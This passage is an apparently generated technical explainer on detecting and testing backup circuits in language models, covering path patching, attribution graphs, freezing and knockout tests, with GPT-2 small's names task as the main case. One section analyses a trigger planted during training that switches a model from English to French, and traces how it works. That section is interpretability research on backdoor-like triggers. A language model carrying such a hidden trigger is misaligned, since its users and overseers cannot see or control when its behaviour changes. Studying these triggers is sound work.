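In the intact model, the route through B alone looks irrelevant. The loss on the third route is negative because cutting it removes the signal that suppresses B, which raises the margin by 1.6. Removing P reveals B's dependence on E.

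The four-run method would give a different figure for the connection from E to P. It lets everything after the receiver respond, so it changes the first and third routes together. B then compensates, and the margin falls by only 0.4. With B frozen at its intact output, the margin falls by the full 2.

Now suppose that B gets the answer from another early component, D, which doesn't depend on E. Removing P still lowers the margin from 2 to 1.6, so ablating P alone doesn't distinguish the two arrangements. If E fails, the margin drops to 0 when P and B share E as their source, but only to 1.6 when B has an independent source and can take over. An investigator can therefore test for a shared source by corrupting E for every later component, then use path patching to find which connections carry the effect.

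### What the backup name movers share with the primaries

In GPT-2 small, path patching showed that the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Several results suggest that the backup name movers depend on the same heads, though this evidence is less direct.

In their circuit search, Chen and colleagues found connections from several S-inhibition heads to a backup name mover. Gong and colleagues found that removing the S-inhibition heads lowered the margin much more than removing the name movers did. We would expect this if removing the S-inhibition heads disables both the name movers and their backups, although the S-inhibition heads might also affect the answer in other ways.

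*Interpretability in the Wild* reversed the S-inhibition signals and let the outputs of all later heads change in response. The model still favored the wrong name, so the backups did not restore the correct answer. But the name movers remained active and copied the wrong name, which may affect the backups differently from removing the name movers.

Prompts can cause a similar failure. When the same researchers repeated "Mary" in an extra sentence, the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 0.7 per cent on ordinary ones. Repeating "John" there instead gave an error rate of 0.4 per cent, so the added length was not the cause. The extra "Mary" makes the S-inhibition heads produce a misleading signal, and a backup that relied on those heads would receive the same signal as the name movers.

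A more direct test would remove the name movers and then path-patch the S-inhibition heads into each backup's query. If a backup can distinguish the names without the S-inhibition heads, its contribution should persist. The result may differ between heads. In the intact model, heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names, so the signal that steers the name movers seems to have little effect on them.

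### Why a good score can omit a route

To score a proposed set of paths, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues feed the counterfactual input to every path outside the set and measure how far the output moves. The proportion explained is

1 − (average change with the proposed paths intact) / (average change with no paths intact)

They tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. The simplest version of the account explained 28.2 per cent of the effect that paths through the model's two induction heads had on the loss. Adding paths through more first-layer heads and a longer stretch of earlier text raised this to 55.2 per cent. They then looked at the tokens where the account failed and found that one of the induction heads also copied words likely to recur, whether or not the preceding words matched. Adding the paths for this behaviour raised the figure to 73.5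 per cent.

Like faithfulness, this score can be perfect even when the explanation leaves out a backup. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical components that decide an output by majority vote. If there are five, any three explain the output completely. In the example with E, P and B, the single route E → P → answer also scores 100 per cent.

The average can also hide prompts that use another route. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest investigating inputs with a large unexplained effect separately, because the model may use a different mechanism on them. With graded prompts, an investigator can calculate the proportion of the effect explained in each difficulty band. If the primary paths explain 95 per cent of the effect on easy prompts and 50 per cent on hard ones, the hard prompts probably involve paths missing from the account, though these may be interference rather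 than a backup.

In an informal study of verb agreement in Gemma-2-2B, a circuit of about 1,000 nodes recovered 53 per cent of the model's performance on average, on prompts where the model was confident. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

### Interaction effects hidden in patching scores

In the worked example, the losses along the three separate routes add up to 0.4, yet changing all three costs 2. The missing 1.6 is an interaction, since E's effect through B depends on what P is doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that patching scores for single components can contain interactions as well. For a component M, they define

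interaction = (loss from corrupting M in the clean run) − (gain from restoring M in the corrupted run)

These are the noising and denoising effects. They can differ because some information bypasses M through the residual stream, and that information is clean in one run and corrupted in the other. If everything after M only added M's output to this information, the interaction would be zero. Otherwise, the interaction can be larger the more the prompt change alters M and the information that bypasses it, and the more nonlinear the later layers are.

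On the names task, corrupting name mover 9.9 in the clean run costs only 0.29, while restoring it in the corrupted run adds 2.58. The interaction is therefore about −2.28. A ranking of GPT-2 small's 144 heads changes accordingly:

| Heads | Rank by noising | Rank by denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover 9.9 | 12 | 1 |
| Four backups that resemble name movers | 15 to 128 | 4 to 12 |
| Nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | 2 to 26 | 19 to 139 |

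Noising finds the heads at the start of the route but ranks most of these backups low. Denoising finds the heads that copy the name but misses nearly all the heads that detect the repetition, because their output is useful only if later heads can act on it. Ranking heads by one method and keeping the top 26 could therefore miss either end of the route.

Using more similar prompts reduces the interaction but does not solve the problem. The rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the counterfactual prompt only swapped the two names, and 0.51 when it contained three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the latter correlation was only 0.15. But a swapped prompt still repeats a name, and noising with it left all four induction heads out of the top 26.

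A negative interaction does not show which component a head backs up. All four backups in the table have a negative interaction, but when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, the effects of 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 changed by at most 0.02 instead of growing as one might expect. The effect of 10.2, whose interaction is small, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

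This result casts some doubt on the original list of eight backups, but it does not show that 10.1 and 10.10 never compensate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured total effects, which include any response from later heads. The original study measured effects that did not pass through other heads. A backup's own contribution could therefore grow while later heads cancel the growth. Head 9.0 is in the same layer as two of the name movers, so it can respond only a little.

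Interactions between groups can also reverse a conclusion about whether a group helps. The heads outside the published circuit help while the circuit is intact, since ablating them lowers the margin by 1.44, but ablating them after the circuit has been ablated raises it by 1.08.

### From a transcoder to an attribution graph

Path patching tests connections one at a time. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair can connect through the receiving head's query, key or value. An attribution graph instead estimates the connections among all the active features on one prompt.

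Ameisen and colleagues first trained a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When they replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts.

To study a particular prompt, they correct the mismatch. They add back the difference between each real MLP output and its reconstruction as a fixed error node, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the real run. The corrected version gives exactly the model's output on that prompt. Each feature's input is now a plain sum, and the connection from a source feature to a target is

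source's activation × weight from source to target

A source with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 therefore contributes 1.5 to its target.

The full graph can have millions of connections. To prune it, the method ignores the signs of the connections into each node and converts their sizes into shares that add up to 1. To get each node's influence, it multiplies the shares along each path from that node to the output and adds up the results. It then removes the least influential nodes and, by default, keeps the connections responsible for about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of connections 500-fold.

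Multiplying the shares makes the early part of a weak route especially easy to lose. Suppose a primary feature has a 90 per cent share of the output and a backup has 10 per cent. A shared early feature supplies half of the primary's input and 30 per cent of the backup's, so its influence is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.48. Another early feature supplies 30 per cent of the backup's input and feeds nothing else, so its influence is only 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Pruning would probably remove that feature first. The backup would then seem to depend only on the shared feature, even though it has an independent source.

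### Where the graph loses the route

Freezing attention can cause the opposite mistake. In Ameisen and colleagues' example, "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects "Sally" in the prompt to the prediction of "Sally", but does not show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. On the names task, the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries, so a graph would show "Mary" reaching the output without showing why the name movers attended to "Mary" rather than "John". Two heads that copy "Mary" could then look like independent routes, even if the same earlier heads determine where both attend.

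A dormant backup may not appear in the graph, because the graph contains only active features. Ameisen and colleagues met a related problem when studying features that make a model decline to answer. Recognising a famous name suppresses these features, so the graph for a question about Michael Jordan omits them. They found the features by comparing such questions with others about an invented person, Michael Batkin. They also propose searching for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active, which would include many dormant backups.

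Even active steps can go missing. In an informal experiment, researchers built a two-layer network to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer works out the two XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features recognised combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. Yet ablating the real second-layer neuron destroys the answer. A set of transcoders trained to imitate one layer each did find the second step.

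The researchers blame the penalty that keeps features sparse. A feature that writes equally to four layers incurs about twice the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, whereas four separate features would incur four times the penalty. Training therefore favours shortcuts from early layers. In Gemma-2-2B, almost all the contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while those in graphs from single-layer transcoders were spread fairly evenly across layers. Nobody knows the true circuits in Gemma, so this comparison does not show which graphs are right. The toy network also has only 16 possible inputs, which makes a shortcut unusually easy to learn.

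If the primary and the backup both use E but the transcoder skips it, both will seem to read the prompt directly, which could hide their shared source. Comparing the graph with one from single-layer transcoders may expose the missing step, but path patching through the real layer is a better check.

Error nodes contribute to later features but have no inputs of their own, so a trace that reaches one cannot continue back to the prompt. In the informal study of verb agreement, which used circuits built from sparse autoencoders, removing the errors from the residual stream destroyed the circuit's performance, but restoring a small group of features in the middle and later layers repaired it completely. The errors therefore seem to matter mainly because those features depend on them. The researchers suspect that the errors contain partly computed features spread over several layers, but their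 attempts to read particular information from the errors were inconclusive. If a backup's main input is an error node, an investigator can continue the trace by path-patching whole heads and MLPs, which does not need a dictionary of features.

### Rebuilding the graph without the primary pathway

To include a dormant backup in the graph, the investigator must ablate the primary pathway in the real model, run the prompt again, and build a new graph from that run. Deleting the primary nodes from the old graph is not enough, because the backup's features were inactive in the original run. The attention patterns, normalisation and error nodes must also come from the new run. The new graph can show what a backup head copies after its attention has changed, but not why the attention changed.

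It is best to compare the two graphs before pruning, because losing the primary pathway raises the share of influence of everything that remains. The same comparison works between easy and hard prompts in an unmodified model. If the backup's features are active only on the hard prompts, the investigator can trace their connections back toward the prompt and check whether they meet the primary pathway along the way.

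The transcoder may describe the damaged model less accurately, because it was trained on activity from the intact one. Ameisen and colleagues found that error nodes dominated the graph for a request written in scrambled letters and capitals, and attributed this to the unusual text. An ablation could have a similar effect. If removing the primary pathway sharply increases the error nodes' share of the influence, part of the backup may be inside them.

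The graph's connections also need testing in the real model. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating the first. But some agreement is automatic. With attention frozen, a direct connection between two features is almost certain to pass, because the intervention and the graph use the same weights. The test is informative when it checks whether the change continues through later features to the answer. Their usual intervention also holds MLP outputs fixed over a range of layers, so a backup within that range cannot respond.

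## Confirming or rejecting a backup circuit

An investigator who has ranked the candidates and traced their connections still has to show that they do the work of a backup. A component can respond strongly to an ablation without helping to restore the answer, or it can matter to every task the model performs. Seven tests, in this order, help to decide:

| Test | A backup passes if | A candidate fails if |
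|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove the primary pathway in steps | Its output and its effect on the margin grow at each step | Both stay flat |
| 2. Remove the primary pathway and freeze the candidate at its intact output | The margin falls further | The margin hardly moves |
| 3. Remove both together | The loss clearly exceeds the sum of the separate losses | The loss is close to that sum |
| 4. Add the candidate to the circuit | The circuit responds to losing the primary pathway much as the model does | The mismatch remains |
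| 5. Remove both and run unrelated text | Predictions change little | Predictions change as much as on the task |
| 6. Repeat the tests with matched random sets | Random sets have much smaller effects | Random sets do about as well |
| 7. Repeat the tests on new prompts | The results hold | The results disappear |

Testing for recruitment first saves effort because it rules out saturating partners, whose output never changes. Freezing a saturating partner has no effect, although the partner would pass the joint ablation test.

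### Recruitment and freezing in GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues ran some version of all seven tests on the names task. For the first test, they removed the three name movers one at a time and measured the average margin the model lost when they also ablated a single candidate head. They did this for the documented backups, the eight heads that their method ranked highest by growth in effect, and random heads.

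| Name movers removed | Documented backups | Heads chosen by growth | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.046 | 0.112 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.114 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.118 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.009 |

The documented backups pass easily, since their effect more than doubles. The evidence for the heads chosen by growth is weaker. Their effect starts high and rises by only about a fifth, and this rise of 0.024 is barely larger than the variation between sets of prompts. Their outputs did grow steadily, by 12 per cent in total, while those of the random heads grew by less than 1 per cent.

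Freezing heads tests whether this response does anything useful. The researchers removed the name movers and held eight chosen heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. Any further fall in the margin measures how much those heads would otherwise have repaired.

| Heads frozen | Further loss of margin | Documented backups among them |
|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 8 |
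| Largest growth in effect | 0.90 ± 0.07 | 4 |
| Largest effect after the removal | 0.03 ± 0.08 | 1 |
| Random | 0.27 ± 0.37 | 0.25 on average |
| GradDrop in the intact model | 1.36 ± 0.03 | 0 |
| Output size follows that of the name movers | 1.97 ± 0.06 | 3 |

When the name movers are removed, self-repair restores about 2.24 of the 2.52 they contribute directly. Heads chosen because their effect grows after the removal account for 0.90 of that 2.24, about 40 per cent. Heads chosen only because their effect is large after the removal account for almost none. The random sets vary so much that one a standard deviation above their average would cause a loss of 0.64, more than the documented backups do, so a single random set would be a poor control.

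A bigger loss is not necessarily better evidence of a backup. Freezing the GradDrop set causes a loss of 1.36, even though the set contains none of the documented backups. One likely reason is that some sets include negative name movers, and freezing those restores their full suppression of the right name. A ranking that repeatedly picked the negative name mover 10.7 also gave a large loss, 1.62, which supports this explanation. Freezing can show that a component carries part of the repair, but the investigator must trace its route to find out whether it supplies the answer independently.

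The joint ablation result is clearer because removing the name movers and the documented backups together does almost twice the damage expected from removing the heads separately.

### Completion and knockout

In the completion test, the researchers added the chosen heads to the circuit. Without backups, the circuit's mismatch with the model was 0.47 with the name movers removed from both. In a knockout test, they removed the name movers and eight chosen heads from the model, then compared the result with removing the name movers and the eight documented backups. The margin distance is the average absolute difference between the margins after the two knockouts. The second-to-last column gives the KL divergence between the model's predictions after the two knockouts. The last column gives the KL divergence between its predictions after the chosen knockout and the intact model's predictions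 on unrelated text.

| Eight heads | Mismatch when added to the circuit | Margin distance after knockout | Difference in predictions after knockout | Change on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Largest growth in effect | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Largest effect after the removal | 0.18 | 1.71 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GradDrop in the intact model | 0.31 | 2.70 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
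| Random | 0.50 | 1.24 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Adding the heads chosen by growth halves the mismatch to 0.24, while adding random heads slightly increases it. Adding the heads with the largest effect after the removal, a cruder choice, reduces it further, to 0.18, even though these heads accounted for almost none of the repair in the freezing test.

This can happen because the mismatch compares only the sizes of two falls in margin. As an invented example, suppose that removing the primary heads lowers the model's margin by 0.3 and the circuit's by 0.8, so the mismatch is 0.5. Adding a backup to the circuit would reduce the circuit's fall, but so would adding a head that halves the primary heads' contribution in the circuit. With that head, the circuit's fall would be 0.4 and the mismatch would shrink to 0.1, even though the head is not a backup. Completion is therefore good evidence only for candidates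 that have already passed the freezing test.

The knockout results are also awkward, because the heads chosen by growth do only slightly better than random heads on margin distance, scoring 0.99 against 1.24. The difference of 0.25 is statistically reliable, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.16 to 0.34. The chosen heads also barely improve on removing no further heads, which would score about 1.02, since removing only the name movers leaves a margin of 2.29 and the documented knockout leaves about 1.27. The difference in predictions separates the chosen heads from the random ones better, at 0.17 against 0.47.

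Part of the problem is that the documented list is incomplete, so a set would be penalised for including real backups that the list omits. Judging a set only by how much its removal lowers accuracy would be worse. Knocking out the GradDrop set reduces accuracy to 18 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the documented set, but it also changes predictions on unrelated text five times as much. Knocking out the heads chosen by growth changes those predictions less than knocking out random heads does. Some change is normal even for a real backup, since these heads also copy names in ordinary text.

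### Matched controls and new prompts

Random heads are often a weak baseline because many of them lie in early layers and cannot respond to the loss of the name movers. Gong and colleagues made a stricter comparison between the five weak name-copying heads they had identified without ablation and heads from the same layers that had similar effects in the intact model.

After the researchers removed the name movers, the five heads' direct contribution rose by 0.19, compared with 0.05 for the controls. Freezing the five heads reduced the margin by 0.51, compared with 0.13 for the controls. This is some of the cleanest evidence for backups in the study, because the researchers had not chosen the heads based on how they responded to an ablation. The controls also contributed some repair, so an investigator should report the difference from the controls as well as the candidates' own score.

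The removed heads need a control too, such as the matched sets of three whose removal did not single out the documented backups.

Evidence from new prompts is more limited. On two other sentence templates, ranking heads by growth separated the documented backups from other heads almost as well as before, with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.92 instead of 0.94. This supports the ranking more than the backup's causal role, because the freezing and completion scores in the tables come from one template. The comparison across eight other models depends heavily on Qwen2.5-7B. Without it, the average damage drops from 6.7 to 3.55 times that of random choices.

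### An animacy circuit with no backup found

How strongly a study can reject a backup circuit depends on how thoroughly it searched for one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* used pairs of prompts such as "The victim was examined by the", where the next noun should be a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", where it should be a thing or an event. The researchers measured the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of nouns for things. They tested GPT-2 small and three models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with three to four billion parameters.

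The first test corrupted the 20 highest-ranked connections in each model by replacing their values with those from the other prompt in the pair. On a scale where 1 is the intact model's response and 0 is the response to the other prompt, the score fell to between 0.01 and 0.06. Corrupting sets of 20 lower-ranked connections left the score at 0.58 or higher.

They then deleted the whole circuit and searched the rest of the model again. These circuits ranged from under 2 per cent of the connections in Qwen to about 13 per cent in the model with the largest circuit. The best replacement scored below 0.0005 in every model. When they deleted only the top 20 connections and searched again, the best replacement scored between 0.02 and 0.06.

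The first experiment is probably more informative. The rest of the model could still respond to the loss of 20 connections, but it restored almost nothing. On the names task, by contrast, the model kept 89 per cent of its margin without the name movers.

The researchers acknowledge that the search could have missed a diffuse backup, or one that can be detected only with a different measure or different prompts. The choice of prompts is a serious concern because they kept only the pairs that the model got right, 45 to 50 per cent of the total, and searched for the circuit using pairs with a clear margin. The search was therefore unlikely to find a backup that works mainly on difficult prompts.

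The location of the cut also matters. The connection from the input to the first MLP is among the highest-scoring, and the verb is the only word that differs between the prompts in a pair. If a primary pathway and a backup both receive information about the verb through that MLP, corrupting the connection disables both. The replacement values also favour the opposite answer, so their effect differs from that of removing the signal. The study therefore gives good evidence against a compact route that bypasses the corrupted connections, but later components could still back one another up.

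### A language trigger with a single bottleneck

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied an eight-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger during training. A particular sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French. Early attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last position, and the MLP in the final layer is mainly responsible for turning it into a preference for French.

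To look for a parallel route, the researchers replaced the model's state at the last position, one layer at a time, with the state from a run in which they had corrupted the trigger. The preference for French disappeared at every layer. From layer 28 onwards, even corrupting the other eight trigger positions together had almost no effect. They conclude that the trigger has no redundant pathway through other positions.

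Their scores for this test exceed 100 per cent, which needs explaining. The score is

100 − 100 × (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words. Suppose that this difference is 5.5 with the trigger, −0.9 with the whole trigger corrupted, and −1.5 after the replacement at one position. The first two values are close to the published medians and the third is invented. The score is then about 109 per cent. It means that the output was even less French than in the corrupted run, since no intervention can remove more than the whole trigger.

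The researchers had corrupted the trigger with random noise, which sometimes damaged the model more generally. In 6 of the 10 cases they inspected, the model produced text such as repeated characters or fragments of code. When they repeated the test at three layers using common English words instead of noise, the scores dropped to around 95 per cent. The bottleneck was still there, but the excess above 100 per cent seems to have come from the noise.

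The result at the last layer is almost guaranteed, because the model predicts the next token from the last position alone. The middle layers provide better evidence. At layer 15, the other positions still held an intact trigger and half the network was still to run, yet later heads did not gather the information again.

This rules out a strong backup through other positions, but not one within the last position, because replacing the whole state there removes a primary pathway and its backup together. No single early head accounted for more than about 3 per cent of the effect, and some of these heads might be able to take over for others.

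It also removes everything else the model has computed there. The trigger clearly depends on the last position, but so does any other prediction. Kulumba and colleagues note that either kind of corruption could make the output nonsensical, but they did not measure the damage to the model's ordinary French.

### When several circuits fit equally well

Even a candidate that passes every test may be one of several that would have passed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* raises this objection based on its circuits for copying rare and common words. In the largest model, two circuits found for words of similar frequency shared only 38 per cent of their combined connections, and two found for words of different frequency shared 37 per cent. The circuits for rare and common words therefore differed from each other little more than circuits from two runs of the same search.

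Only 1 or 2 per cent of the connections found for just one frequency band reappeared in repeated searches, while 57 to 82 per cent of those common to every band appeared in all three. Adding the band-specific connections to the common ones improved accuracy on other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on the band where the researchers had found them. The researchers conclude that the search is sampling from a class of interchangeable circuits.

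The backup name movers may have the same problem. Only half of the heads chosen by growth are on the documented list, yet the chosen group reduces the circuit's mismatch slightly more than the documented backups do. The ranking is fairly stable, with an average overlap of 85 per cent between the top eight heads from different sets of prompts, but the choice could still be arbitrary.

It is safer to claim that a backup exists than that a particular list of components is the backup. The tests can support a statement such as "with these three heads removed, these eight carry 0.90 of the repaired margin on prompts of this kind", but they cannot show that no other eight would do as well. An investigator can name individual components with more confidence by repeating the search on fresh prompts and keeping only those that appear in most runs. In the copying study, this kind of majority vote also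 raised the circuits' accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

A claim that a backup works through particular connections needs a test that keeps only those connections. Researchers often keep every output of each component in a circuit, even if the circuit includes only one of that component's connections. In the copying study, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### A worked case

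All the numbers in this example are invented. The task is to choose the right name despite distractors. The prompts form four bands of increasing difficulty, with 20 prompts in each. The primary pathway, P, consists of three attention heads. The candidate backup, F, is a feature in a later layer.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Support fraction of F, by activity, from easiest to hardest band | 0, 0, 0, 0.60 |
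| The same on held-out prompts, 40 per band | 0, 0, 0.03, 0.55 |
| Easy prompts, intact model | Margin 3.0, F inactive |
| Easy prompts, P scaled down by half | Margin 2.7, activation of F 1.1 |
| Easy prompts, P removed | Margin 2.3, activation of F 2.4 |
| Easy prompts, P removed and F frozen | Margin 1.2 |
| Easy prompts, P removed and matched random features frozen | Margin 2.2 |
| Direct contribution of P | 2.4 on easy prompts, 0.8 on the hardest |
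| Hardest prompts, before and after ablating F | Margin 0.9, then 0.2 |

F is a candidate backup because it is present on 12 of the 20 hardest prompts and none of the 60 others. This pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it holds on new prompts. But F could still be handling an extra subtask or responding to prompt length.

Removing P on easy prompts still switches F on, and F activates more strongly as P weakens. This makes both explanations less likely, because these prompts contain no extra subtask and their length has not changed. F might still be responding to the model's uncertainty.

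Freezing F tests this. P contributes 2.4 directly, but removing it causes a drop of only 0.7, so the rest of the model makes up 1.7. Also holding F at zero, its value in the intact model, causes a further drop of 1.1, so F accounts for about two-thirds of the compensation. Freezing random features instead causes a further drop of only 0.1.

Joint ablation gives the same result here. Removing P lowers performance by 0.7, removing F has no effect, and removing both lowers it by 1.8, which is again 1.1 more than the sum of the separate effects. Because F is inactive in the intact model, freezing it and ablating it are the same intervention, so the two tests count as one piece of evidence.

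F also passes the remaining tests. Adding F to the circuit reduces the mismatch with the model from 1.4 to 0.3, and removing F along with P changes predictions on unrelated text no more than removing random features does. On the hardest prompts, P contributes much less than usual and ablating F lowers the margin by 0.7. F is therefore part of a backup for P, and both ablation and difficult prompts bring it into use.

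The margin of 1.2, measured with P removed and F frozen, is the decisive evidence that F is a backup for P. If the margin had been 2.2, F would still appear only on hard prompts and still switch on as P weakened, but freezing it would lower the margin no more than freezing random features. F would therefore not be compensating for the loss of P. The investigator should then reject it as a backup, even if adding it to the circuit reduced the mismatch, and look for another reason why the model depends on F on the hardest prompts.
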